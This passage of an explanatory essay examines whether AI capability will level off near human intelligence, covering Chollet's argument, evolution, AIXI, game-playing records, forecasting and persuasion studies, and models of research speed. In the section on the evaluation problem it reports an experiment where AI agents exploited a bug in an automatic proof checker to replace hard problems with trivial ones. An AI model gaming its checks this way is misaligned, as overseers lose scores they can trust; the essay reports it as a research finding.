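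Chollet accepts that machines will have other advantages, including faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. He treats these as separate from intelligence and thinks people can mostly get them from external tools.

Towell gives the most detailed reply in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* (2026), and thinks this is the weakest part of the argument. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can still think about only a handful at once. However good the notes are, the owner cannot see patterns that involve all 500 together. His example is protein folding, in which thousands of parts of a molecule affect one another at the same time. Biologists had supercomputers and decades of laboratory work, but they could not predict most structures well until DeepMind built its AI system AlphaFold.

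Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is an external tool that people built and now use. The dispute would then be partly about words. His claim would also be less reassuring, because a machine with a vast working memory may do things that no unaided person can, whether or not we call the difference intelligence.

Towell also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no algorithm beats all others across every possible problem. He concludes that human minds are well rounded only for the problems our ancestors faced. However, the theorem gives equal weight to problems with no pattern, and the world is full of patterns, so one learner can still be better than another at every problem that actually comes up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made a similar objection in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), after Chollet had used the theorem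 to argue against general intelligence.

Towell cites scores on ARC as evidence that people are near the optimum. ARC is a set of puzzles that Chollet designed to test learning from a few examples. Towell puts people's score at about 85% and says AI systems score much lower, but that comparison is out of date. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports 97.5% for that model on the original puzzles. People can solve every environment in the newer ARC-AGI-3. The best AI score on it was about 0.5% in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with neutral software six months later.

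These scores don't show that the systems learn efficiently in Chollet's sense, because the systems had a huge amount of training before they saw the puzzles. Chollet evidently thinks machines could become better learners. His laboratory, Ndea, aims to build AI that can handle entirely new problems with little additional training, according to The Decoder.

### What evolution could reach

A common argument that human intelligence is at an optimum is based on natural selection. Intelligence made people the dominant species, so selection should have kept increasing it until more intelligence no longer gave a reproductive advantage. On this view, people today have reached that point.

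However, natural selection favors greater mental ability only if it leads to more surviving offspring on balance. In *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (2011), Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argue that greater mental ability would have had drawbacks elsewhere. A larger head makes birth more dangerous. Some improvements also harm other mental functions. For example, a person who remembered everything would have trouble forgetting painful events or picking out what matters.

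Brains also need a lot of energy. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest, or around 20 watts. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains. Chips currently need far more energy than brains for many tasks, but their owners can buy it, while our ancestors were limited by the food they could find. Nerve signals are also slow. They travel at no more than about 120 metres a second, and signals in a fibre-optic cable are over a million times faster.

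Intelligence may also have been worth more to the group than to the person who had it. If one member invents a better trap, the others can copy it without feeding a larger brain. Selection on individuals would then stop raising intelligence well below the level best for the group. People have also probably had language for only a few thousand generations, which is little time for major changes to the brain to evolve.

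Miles gives a different evolutionary argument in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (Philosophy Now, 2024). He draws on the biologist John Maynard Smith, who counted language as the last of eight major transitions in the history of life. Miles thinks there are two ceilings on intelligence. Animals stay below the lower one because clever animals cheat, and cheating breaks up large groups. Human ancestors got past it once their brains could support shared concepts and culture could hold groups of thousands together. Miles argues that group life then no longer depended on genes, so selection had nothing left to act on and stopped making people more intelligent. He concludes that no naturally evolved mind anywhere will be much more intelligent than ours.

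Selection continued after culture began. For example, the ability to digest milk as an adult spread after people started keeping dairy animals, so a cultural change can create new selection. Even if Miles is right, his argument supports the opposite of Chollet's conclusion. If selection stopped soon after brains became good enough for language and culture, people would be near the minimum intelligence needed for a civilisation, and there would be no reason to think they are near the maximum. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew roughly that conclusion in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Miles also limits his claim to natural evolution. He doesn't expect AI to stop at a safe level, and he fears that a general AI developed by imitating biology would lack human compassion.

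So evolution gives little reason to think that human minds are close to what is possible. The wide range of ability among people gives little reason to think so either. The most able people's brains have the same general plan as everyone else's, and the outcome studies found no level at which extra ability stopped helping.

### The universal reasoner

Genewein and colleagues start from the upper limit by describing a perfect reasoner. They use AIXI, a mathematical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote the report. AIXI treats every environment that a computer program could generate as a possible description of the world. It initially gives each environment a weight of 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. A 10-bit environment therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit environment. AIXI updates the weights as it receives observations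 and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

An agent's Legg–Hutter score uses the same weights:

score = sum over all environments of 2^−K × (expected reward in that environment)

By definition, AIXI has the highest possible score. It doesn't do best in every environment, but no agent does better on the weighted average.

A simplified version of its prediction method shows why learning from experience has an optimum. Suppose the world produces a fixed sequence of zeros and ones, and the shortest program that generates it has K bits. The total weight of all programs is at most 1, and this shortest program has weight 2^−K. At each step, the predictor chooses the symbol predicted by the programs with most of the remaining weight, then discards every program that was wrong. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight. The shortest program is never wrong, so the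 remaining weight can't fall below 2^−K, and the predictor makes at most K mistakes, however long the sequence is.

Chollet is therefore right that learning from experience has an upper limit. It is much harder to say how close people are to it. AIXI and the Legg–Hutter score are both incomputable, meaning that no program can carry out the calculations exactly, so nobody can work out a person's score and compare it with the maximum.

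Genewein and colleagues note that programs can approximate AIXI, and that more computing power brings them closer to it. The simplest of these programs need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains in intelligence. This is a strong form of diminishing returns, but nobody would use these methods in practice. Better methods narrow the search with assumptions about which explanations are likely. Those assumptions can also limit how capable a system becomes, and researchers then need a better design to get past that limit.

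Physics also sets limits. Landauer's limit, for instance, is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts would be enough for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. A common rough estimate is that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. Even if each operation required a thousand erasures, the limit would allow several thousand times as much computation for the same energy.

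Results about which problems are hard to compute don't put an upper limit near human ability either. Even a superintelligence could not play provably perfect chess, because that would require searching more positions than any computer could examine. But Genewein and colleagues point out that a program can play very well using approximations, which require far less search. They think it may often be impossible to know how good an approximation can get without finding it and running it.

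### How quickly machines passed people

Games provide the longest record of machines passing through the human range. In 1967 the chess program Mac Hack played in human tournaments with an Elo rating of roughly 1400 to 1500, the level of an ordinary club player. Belle reached 2250, a master's rating, in 1983. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who was rated about 2800. Programs took about thirty years to go from club player to champion, and the step from master to champion took fourteen of those years.

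Chess programs kept improving at about the same pace after they overtook the best human players. The strongest programs now have ratings of around 3600, while the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. If the two rating scales matched exactly, Carlsen at his best would score about 1.6% of the points against such a program. The scales don't quite match, because programs earn their ratings mostly by playing each other.

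In Go, the change was faster. In 2012 the program Zen beat the professional Masaki Takemiya, but only with a head start of four stones. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016. Around New Year 2017, a later version won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals. DeepMind rated the three versions of AlphaGo, in order, at 3,144, 3,739 and 4,858. Later in 2017 it rated AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without any human games, at 5,185.

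Other tasks show similar speed. On ImageNet, a test of recognizing photographs, the best program's error rate fell from about 15% in 2012 to under 4% in 2015. A trained person's error rate is about 5%. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 98%, though Epoch AI had corrected the problem set in between.

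None of these records shows a pause at the level of the best people. Morning Coffee's *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026) calls it anthropocentric to count on a plateau around the human level. For games that is clearly right, because the best human player is only the best of the people who have tried.

The lesson is harder to extend to other work, because games have exact rules, a clear winner and practice that is quick and easy to repeat. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, whereas a person who played ten games a day for forty years would play 146,000. Medical researchers can't run trials at anything like that speed. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* reports the criticism that AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero have been of little use outside board games, although their way of combining several networks is now common in larger systems.

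A high rating can also hide weaknesses. Some people who lost to OpenAI's Dota system could beat it after a few days of practice. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games of Go against a program far above professional level, using a tactic that another program had helped find.

Researchers also chose games that could be played better than the best humans played them. By contrast, any attentive adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can do better. Smith suspects that some important abilities may be like noughts and crosses in this respect. He suggests that people may already be near the maximum at finding patterns in sparse data and combining them into judgement, because evolution specialised them for it. This is a guess, and nobody has measured the maximum for judgement.

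The Dota system and AlphaGo Zero also surpassed people at their games while learning much less efficiently, because they had enormous amounts of practice. So even if Chollet is right that people are close to optimal at learning, that doesn't limit how skilled a system can become at tasks it can easily practice in large amounts.

### The frictions that might stop AI near the human level

Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system about as capable as the median person at most mental tasks. They call a system superintelligent only if it could outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They list seven frictions that could slow or stop progress between these two levels, with possible ways around each.

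| Friction | What could go wrong | What could offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data wall | Developers run out of good training data | Simulations and data that AI systems generate |
| Cost and resources | Money, chips or energy run short | Income from AI and more efficient systems |
| Limits of neural networks | Current methods can't produce AGI | New methods |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort | AI systems that do research |
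| Abstraction barrier | AI systems can't form new concepts | Learning by interaction, or groups of systems |
| Evaluation problem | Nobody can measure superhuman ability well enough | AI systems that create tests |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public anger lead to limits | Competition between firms and countries |

Most of these obstacles could stop AI at any level. The abstraction barrier and the evaluation problem are more relevant to Chollet's claim, because they are reasons AI might stop near human level in particular.

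The abstraction barrier is a hypothesis of Alexander Lerchner, who also co-wrote the report. Current systems learn from text in which people have already turned the world into concepts such as force and cause. They may be able to recombine these concepts but not invent new ones. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, where the text contains only the science known before Newton. They think this model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity.

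No single person could have done that either. People got from Newton to Einstein through more than two centuries of experiments and argument, so a fair test would let a large group of AI systems run experiments too. The hypothesis still identifies something important that AI may lack. Genewein and colleagues think achievements such as AlphaGo's surprising moves and the proof of new theorems were mostly discoveries within concepts that people supplied.

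Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist whom they cite, suggests a related advantage for people. We speak and read slowly compared with how fast our brains process information, and this may force us to compress what we know into general ideas, which machines that can share everything they know might never need to do. Towell makes a similar point about working memory, which he sees as both the source of human abstraction and its limit.

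Developers need to tell whether a change has made a system better. The evaluation problem is that once systems exceed people, human judges have no better answers to compare the systems' answers with. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and other agents soon used the same trick. Some agents tried to report the cheating but had no power to stop it. When a test fails like this, scores can keep rising while ability stays the same.

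Genewein and colleagues think AI would stall exactly at the human level only if several of the frictions were impossible to overcome. They think it more likely, though with low confidence, that AI will either level off before AGI or move fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of superintelligence. Their forecast assumes that developers solve the problem of keeping AI safe, so it doesn't imply that either outcome would be harmless.

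### Many copies of one mind

Even if Chollet is right and no single system ever thinks much better than a clever person, a developer could run many copies of a system, each thinking faster than a person does. A hundred thousand copies running at ten times human speed would do as much work as a million people working the same hours. If the copies ran all 168 hours of the week, they would do as much as 4.2 million people working 40 hours each.

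That figure holds for separate tasks, such as answering questions from millions of patients. It is much too high for a single project in which some steps have to wait for others. Let s be the share of the work that one copy must do in sequence. The rest can be divided among all the copies. Compared with one person working the same hours, the group completes the project faster by a factor of

10 / (s + (1 − s)/100,000)

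| Share that can't be divided (s) | Speed compared with one person |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | about 9,900 |
| 1% | about 1,000 |
| 10% | about 100 |
| 50% | about 20 |

If a project would take one person 100 years and 10% of the work were indivisible, a team of 100 people would need about 11 years, and the 100,000 copies would need about one. Almost all of that improvement comes from the copies' speed. At human speed, the copies would still need ten years, because the indivisible part alone would take that long. If another 5% of the project were spent waiting for something in the outside world, such as a crop to grow, the fast copies would need about six years.

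The formula also leaves out the effort of coordination, which normally grows with the size of a group. AI systems may need less of it than people do. Genewein and colleagues imagine an AI chief executive that could speak with every employee, so the company would need fewer layers of management. If one AI system masters a new technique, developers can also use its experience to train its identical copies, while each human apprentice has to start almost from the beginning.

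A disadvantage of using copies of an AI system is that they tend to make the same mistakes. If 100,000 copies estimated a quantity and their errors were independent, the average of their estimates would have an error about 316 times smaller than that of a single estimate. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average's error would be at most about 29% smaller, however many copies took part. Human organisations benefit from people with different training and experience. Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question whether groups of very similar AI systems can gain as much.

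They nevertheless think a large enough group of human-level systems would probably exceed human abilities, at least in the amount of work it could do. This is their main reason for doubting that AI will plateau near the human level. They cite an estimate that the number of AI systems developers can run could grow about 25-fold a year.

Smith makes the same point in economic terms. The number of human minds depends on how many children people have, and birth rates are falling in most countries. Machine intelligence is physical capital, so companies can build more of it by investing part of what they earn. He compares this to discovering how to manufacture more land in any city.

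Smith thinks machines' capacity for handling data could also raise productivity, even at human-level intelligence. The German company Zeiss makes extremely precise mirrors using techniques spread among many employees, none of whom knows them all. AI systems with enough sensors might collect such knowledge from a factory and test improvements quickly. Smith also suspects that AI could use patterns too complex for people to understand. A reader replied on Noahpinion that recording what workers do doesn't reveal why they do it, and Smith agreed that his proposal was speculative.

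The same reader objected that societies don't accumulate capital indefinitely. Machines wear out, and each extra one adds less when there are only so many people to use it. Smith accepts this and expects AI to raise capital per person, as industrial machinery did, without making output explode. But ordinary machines have diminishing returns largely because they need workers to run them. A system that can do a person's work would loosen that limit, at least for mental work. The number of copies of the system would then depend mostly on the cost of chips and electricity and on how much their work could earn.

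## What better reasoning cannot buy: noise, chaos and slow experiments

A company running a million copies of a brilliant AI system would still have to wait for a drug trial to finish, and none of the copies could predict next week's lottery numbers. Many outcomes depend on chance, on facts that nobody has recorded or on slow physical processes. This is the best reason to expect falling returns from using more capable AI, even if developers can keep raising capability.

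### Irreducible error

Irreducible error is the part of prediction error that no reasoner can remove with the information available. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 60% of the time and each toss is independent. Always guessing heads is right 60% of the time in the long run. Guessing heads on a random 60% of tosses and tails on the rest is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). No strategy does better than 60%, so once a reasoner has noticed the bias, more intelligence won't improve its guesses. The irreducible loss in language-model training is the same idea applied to text.

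Forecasters usually give probabilities instead of guesses. A common score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster gives heads a probability of q, the average score for the coin is

0.24 + (q − 0.6)²

and lower is better. The 0.24 is irreducible, and the second term is the forecaster's own error. A forecaster who says 65% instead of 60% adds only 0.0025, about 1% of the total. It would take about 1,500 such questions to tell the two forecasters apart with reasonable confidence.

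A small edge can still be worth a lot. Someone who bet a fifth of their money on heads at even odds each time this coin was tossed would typically have about 50,000 times as much after 540 tosses. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a developer at the AI forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so luck probably helped. Such gains also depend on others continuing to offer the wrong odds.

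More information can reduce the error even when more intelligence can't. Someone who measured the coin's speed and spin as it left the thumb could do better than 60%. But in some systems, better measurement helps surprisingly little.

### Chaos

In a chaotic system, a tiny error in measuring the present state grows exponentially over time. Suppose errors double every two days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely then keeps the forecast useful for about twenty more days, because a thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. A millionfold improvement adds about forty days. Forecast range grows only as the logarithm of precision, and once a reasoner's model of the system is accurate, better reasoning with the same instruments can't extend the forecast.

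Better measurements probably extend weather forecasts by less than in this example. According to Hindustan Times, weather forecasts become random at about 15 days. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as single clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones. Each extra level of detail would then extend the forecast by less than the one before. If the first adds eight days, the next four, the next two and so on, the total never reaches sixteen days, however fine the measurements.

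In an Asia Times essay that discusses chaos, Noah Smith quotes Clifford Sosin, who describes our knowledge as a sparse set of facts and intelligence as what fills the gaps between them. Sosin thinks AI fills these gaps superbly in coding, mathematics and most administrative work, where solutions vary smoothly and are easy to check. But he argues that most of the universe consists of complex systems, where even a much smarter reasoner has to get new facts from the real world. Smith adds that unlimited data might still not be enough, since the resources needed to extract more information from it could grow without limit.

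Chaos limits prediction more than it limits control. An engineer doesn't need to know next month's weather to design a house that will survive any likely storm. An autopilot can keep an unstable aircraft level by making many small corrections, each based on a forecast only a fraction of a second ahead.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel argues that reasoning is also limited by the number of possibilities to consider. If a decision depends on 24 yes-or-no factors that all affect one another, there are about 17 million combinations. With 300 factors, there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe. Heylighen concludes that no physical computer could work out the value of every outcome in a realistic situation. He uses this mainly to argue against scenarios in which an AI pursues one fixed goal at everyone's expense.

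Heylighen's argument rules out perfect decisions, just as the size of chess rules out provably perfect play, but a reasoner can be far better than people without being perfect. He accepts that AI may well come to make better decisions than people, provided nobody tries to program its values explicitly. He thinks language models avoid most of the search because they have absorbed a sense of relevance from human writing.

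### Forecasting

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that trained people are already close to the limit of possible performance in some important areas. They say that machines beat people easily at chess because people are slow, but that speed matters little in most other work. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They leave open how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as giving probabilities that are consistently too high or too low.

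Most people are not near the limit of forecasting accuracy. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times, compared ordinary forecasters with superforecasters, the people with the best records. Looking 300 days ahead, superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could looking 60 days ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor claim only that there is little room to improve on the best forecasters.

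AI quickly reached the level of the best human forecasters. In February, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting competitions, announced that its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, a changing set of questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a post in the newsletter Telling the Future, explains that parity here means a difference too small to detect statistically.

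On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The winning system's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimates that he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

The Cup tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction only loosely. Some questions were political, such as whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres, but others were about a hantavirus outbreak and the price of oil. The Cup was open to anyone, and the human entrants may not have been the world's best or have worked in trained teams. A ranking also doesn't show how much better the winner was, and luck decides many of the places when the leaders are all close to the limit. Telling the Future, whose author works with Preseen, compares such wins to "exhibition results".

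The ForecastBench result is a better comparison, but parity is compatible with the prediction. If the best people are near the limit, AI should catch up with them and then stop improving. The prediction will fail only if AI moves clearly ahead, which the LessWrong post *AI Is Not Normal Technology* predicts. *Telling the Future* also argues that AI forecasters are not close to their ceiling, because some of their faults look easy to fix, such as being unable to read some web pages that people can.

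AI has not yet been shown to forecast well on harder kinds of question. One kind is the conditional forecast, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on such questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts the blog consulted thought it was still behind the top superforecasters. The Cup also covered only four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge on forecasts that span years, although nobody has been able to test this rigorously.

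AI could change how people use forecasts even if it never becomes more accurate than the best human forecasters. Superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 for a forecast and take a week to produce it, while the AI company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. AI systems can also practise on past events in a way that human forecasters can't, because people can't forget what happened. Developers can give a system only the information available at some past date, test it on what happened next, then wipe its memory and try again.

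### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interest. The best recent evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026). Its four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations, compared AI systems with several groups of people, including elite debaters.

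In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the change in agreement with the change after a non-political chat.

| Persuader | Average increase in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
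| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and by 4.1 points after it.

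The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed and volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Across the groups, persuaders who made more checkable claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones.

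At equal speed and length, the best people matched the AI. This supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because we would expect it if the best people were near the limit of what skilful argument can do. But Narayanan and Kapoor had dismissed speed as irrelevant in most areas, and here it probably explains most of the AI's lead.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

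None of these experiments tests the exact prediction. Participants lose nothing by changing an opinion, and the most anyone could lose in the donation experiment was £1. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. A proper test would have to try to persuade people to do something that clearly harmed them, which would be hard to arrange ethically. The experiments do show that human experts are not at the limit of persuasion by text message. Other people, such as experienced salespeople, might do better than those in the study.

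Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. Among the 2,782 who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

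### Waiting

Suppose a project consists of 80% thinking and 20% waiting for experiments. If the thinking becomes s times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/s)

If waiting takes up a fifth of a project, thinking ten times as fast makes the project 3.6 times as fast, and thinking a hundred times as fast makes it 4.8 times as fast. Infinitely fast thinking would make it five times as fast, so a ten-year project would still take two years. If waiting took up half of the project, the maximum gain would be twofold.

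Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist, and the economist Ioana Marinescu apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide production into a physical sector, whose output is P, and an intelligence sector, whose output is I. Physical things such as an excavator's shovel change the world, and intelligence reduces waste in how people use them. Even a perfect driver can't move more earth than the excavator can lift. Total output is

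Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where τ is the weight of the physical sector. The constant ρ sets how easily one sector can replace the other, which economists express as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). If the elasticity is below 1, the sectors are complements, meaning that each needs the other, and output has a ceiling when only intelligence grows. If it is above 1, they are substitutes and there is no ceiling.

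The table shows total output when the sectors have equal weight and physical output stays at 1. Kording and Marinescu use an elasticity of 0.6, and the table also includes 1.5 for comparison.

| Output of the intelligence sector | Total output, elasticity 0.6 | Total output, elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 166 |
| Without limit | 2.83 | Without limit |

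The conclusion therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured. Kording and Marinescu borrowed the 0.6 from research on how easily machines replace workers in American manufacturing, reasoning that machines resemble the physical sector and workers resemble the intelligence sector. The comparison is rough, since factory workers also do physical work. The ceiling also depends on the weights given to the two sectors. If the physical sector had a weight of 30%, the ceiling would be about 6 instead of 2.83.

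The ceiling also rises in proportion to physical output, so AI could raise it by helping to build more factories and robots. Kording and Marinescu expect this to be slow. The average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, and the decline is slowing. The price of a fixed AI capability has fallen much faster.

The modest effects of earlier technology, which some cite as evidence of saturation, don't show that intelligence itself has stopped helping. Computers and communications equipment never added more than about one percentage point a year to economic growth, even at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s, and Danish workers who used AI chatbots saved only about 3% of their time. But these numbers would also be low if companies were slow to adopt the technology or if early chatbots were not very good.

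### How much intelligence can speed up a search

Hendrik Luuk, who works in research at the drug company Pfizer, has tried to put a limit on how much faster a more intelligent researcher makes discoveries. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models a researcher who tests one hypothesis at a time. With probability β, the researcher picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise the researcher picks at random, and a random pick succeeds with probability r. The chance that a test succeeds is

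β + (1 − β)r

Suppose 5% of hypotheses are productive. A perfect researcher (β = 1) succeeds every time, while a researcher with β = 0.1 succeeds 14.5% of the time, so the perfect one is 6.9 times as fast. The advantage grows as productive hypotheses become rarer, but it cannot exceed 10, the ratio of the two values of β.

Luuk also ran simulations in which some discoveries depend on earlier ones and nine useless hypotheses accompany each potentially useful one. In the version meant to resemble physical science, each test takes 100 units of time. On average, a researcher with β = 0.1 needed 8,753 units to make all the discoveries within reach, one with β = 0.9 needed 979, and a perfect one needed 902. If each test took a month, the first researcher would need about seven years, the second about ten months and the perfect one about nine months. Better choices eliminate nearly all the wasted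 tests, but the perfect researcher still has to wait for about nine successful ones.

The upper limit on the speed-up follows from how Luuk defines intelligence. Because β can't exceed 1, no researcher can be more than 1/β times as fast as a person whose intelligence is β. That limit is 10 if the person's β is 0.1 and 1,000 if it is 0.001. Luuk chose the values himself, and nobody has measured β for people, so we can't use the formula to work out how much faster than people an AI could be.

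The model also assumes that intelligence can't shorten a test. Luuk calls this the model's strongest structural commitment. He accepts that better instruments could make later tests much faster, although people would first have to develop and check the instruments. He also accepts that the limits are much weaker in digital work, where experiments run at computer speed. In his digital simulation, the perfect researcher finished in 9.4 units of time instead of 902.

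### Better experiments and patterns too complex to state

A good reasoner can reduce the time spent waiting for experiments. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 samples is contaminated and each test takes a week. Testing them one at a time would take about 500 weeks on average. A cleverer scientist would give each sample a ten-digit binary number and prepare ten mixtures. The first mixture would contain a little of every sample whose first digit is 1, the second a little of every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. A mixture tests positive only if the contaminated sample's number has a 1 in that position, so the ten results give the full number. The laboratory can run all ten tests in the same week.

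Luuk's model excludes this kind of plan because each of his tests checks a single hypothesis. He argues that more informative experiments would reduce the number of tests only by a constant factor, but that factor can be large. The plan helps only if the contamination can still be detected after the samples are mixed. No plan can show within a week whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years.

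Better instruments can have a similar effect. The international project to sequence the human genome ran for thirteen years, until 2003, whereas a modern machine can sequence a person's genome in about a day. In the project with 20% waiting, halving the waiting time would raise the maximum gain from fivefold to tenfold. But people took decades to develop fast sequencing machines, and each generation needed physical testing. AI might shorten that process without eliminating it.

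Better reasoning can also find conclusions that existing facts already support. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* gives the example of Charles Darwin. The results of natural selection were visible everywhere, and many people before him could have explained them. Albert Einstein developed general relativity when a small oddity in Mercury's orbit was almost the only observation that called for it. Luuk replies that such ideas become knowledge only after someone confirms them. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. The two points are compatible, because reasoning can help people choose which experiments are worth building even when it can't replace them.

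Smith gives a reason to think human error is a poor guide to irreducible error. He suggests the world may contain "cloud laws", regularities too complex for a person to grasp or explain but not chaotic. His main example is language. Researchers spent decades looking, with little success, for simple rules that would let a computer converse like a person. Language models now converse reliably, although nobody can write down the rules they use. Smith thinks economics, air turbulence and some unusual materials might have similar patterns. If he is right, part of what human experts treat as noise is a pattern they can't see, and AI could use it without anyone understanding it.

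This is speculation for every example except language, which is an especially favourable case. Developers had trillions of words to train on, and most of the patterns in them came from human minds, which find those patterns easy to use. A complex pattern also takes much more data than a simple one to distinguish from coincidence.

### Mathematics, biology and politics

How soon these limits matter depends on the field. Mathematics has no irreducible error like the coin's, because a proof either works or doesn't, and a computer can often check it quickly. Smith reports that an AI model recently disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years, and that Terence Tao used AI to help him understand the solution. Much code is also quick to test. There is little sign yet that better reasoning has stopped helping with either, although a software company still has to wait to find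 out whether customers want its product.

In biology, more intelligence probably helps a lot at the start of a project and much less at the end. Luuk cites an estimate that about 10^33 molecules might work as drugs. Nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of them, so choosing well is extremely valuable. But making a chosen molecule takes days or weeks, testing whether it is toxic takes weeks or months, and clinical trials take years. A faster reasoner could improve the choice of molecule and the design of the trial, but patients would still need time to respond to treatment.

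The common cold shows how several delays can combine. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that FutureSearch's AI gave a 7% chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of work has not produced a vaccine. A new treatment would also need trials and official approval, and many people might not use a nasal spray regularly to avoid a mild illness. Better reasoning could help most with the biology and less with the other steps. However, the forecast assumed no transformative acceleration from AI, so it is weak evidence about what much more capable systems could do.

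In politics, the best human forecasters may be close to the limit of prediction. The United States has held only sixty presidential elections, each in different circumstances, which is very little data for learning a complex pattern. AI has matched the best forecasters over a few months but has not clearly beaten them. Persuasion leaves more room for improvement, but much of the AI's advantage there came from writing quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. A campaign might therefore gain more from running millions of conversations at once, and repeating them before the effect fades, than from using a system that reasons better.

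## Whether AI research on AI escapes diminishing returns

Much of AI research consists of writing code, running it and studying the results, so it avoids many of the delays that slow medical research. AI systems can also do this work themselves. If they take over the research, each improvement adds to the effort available for finding the next one, a process called recursive self-improvement.

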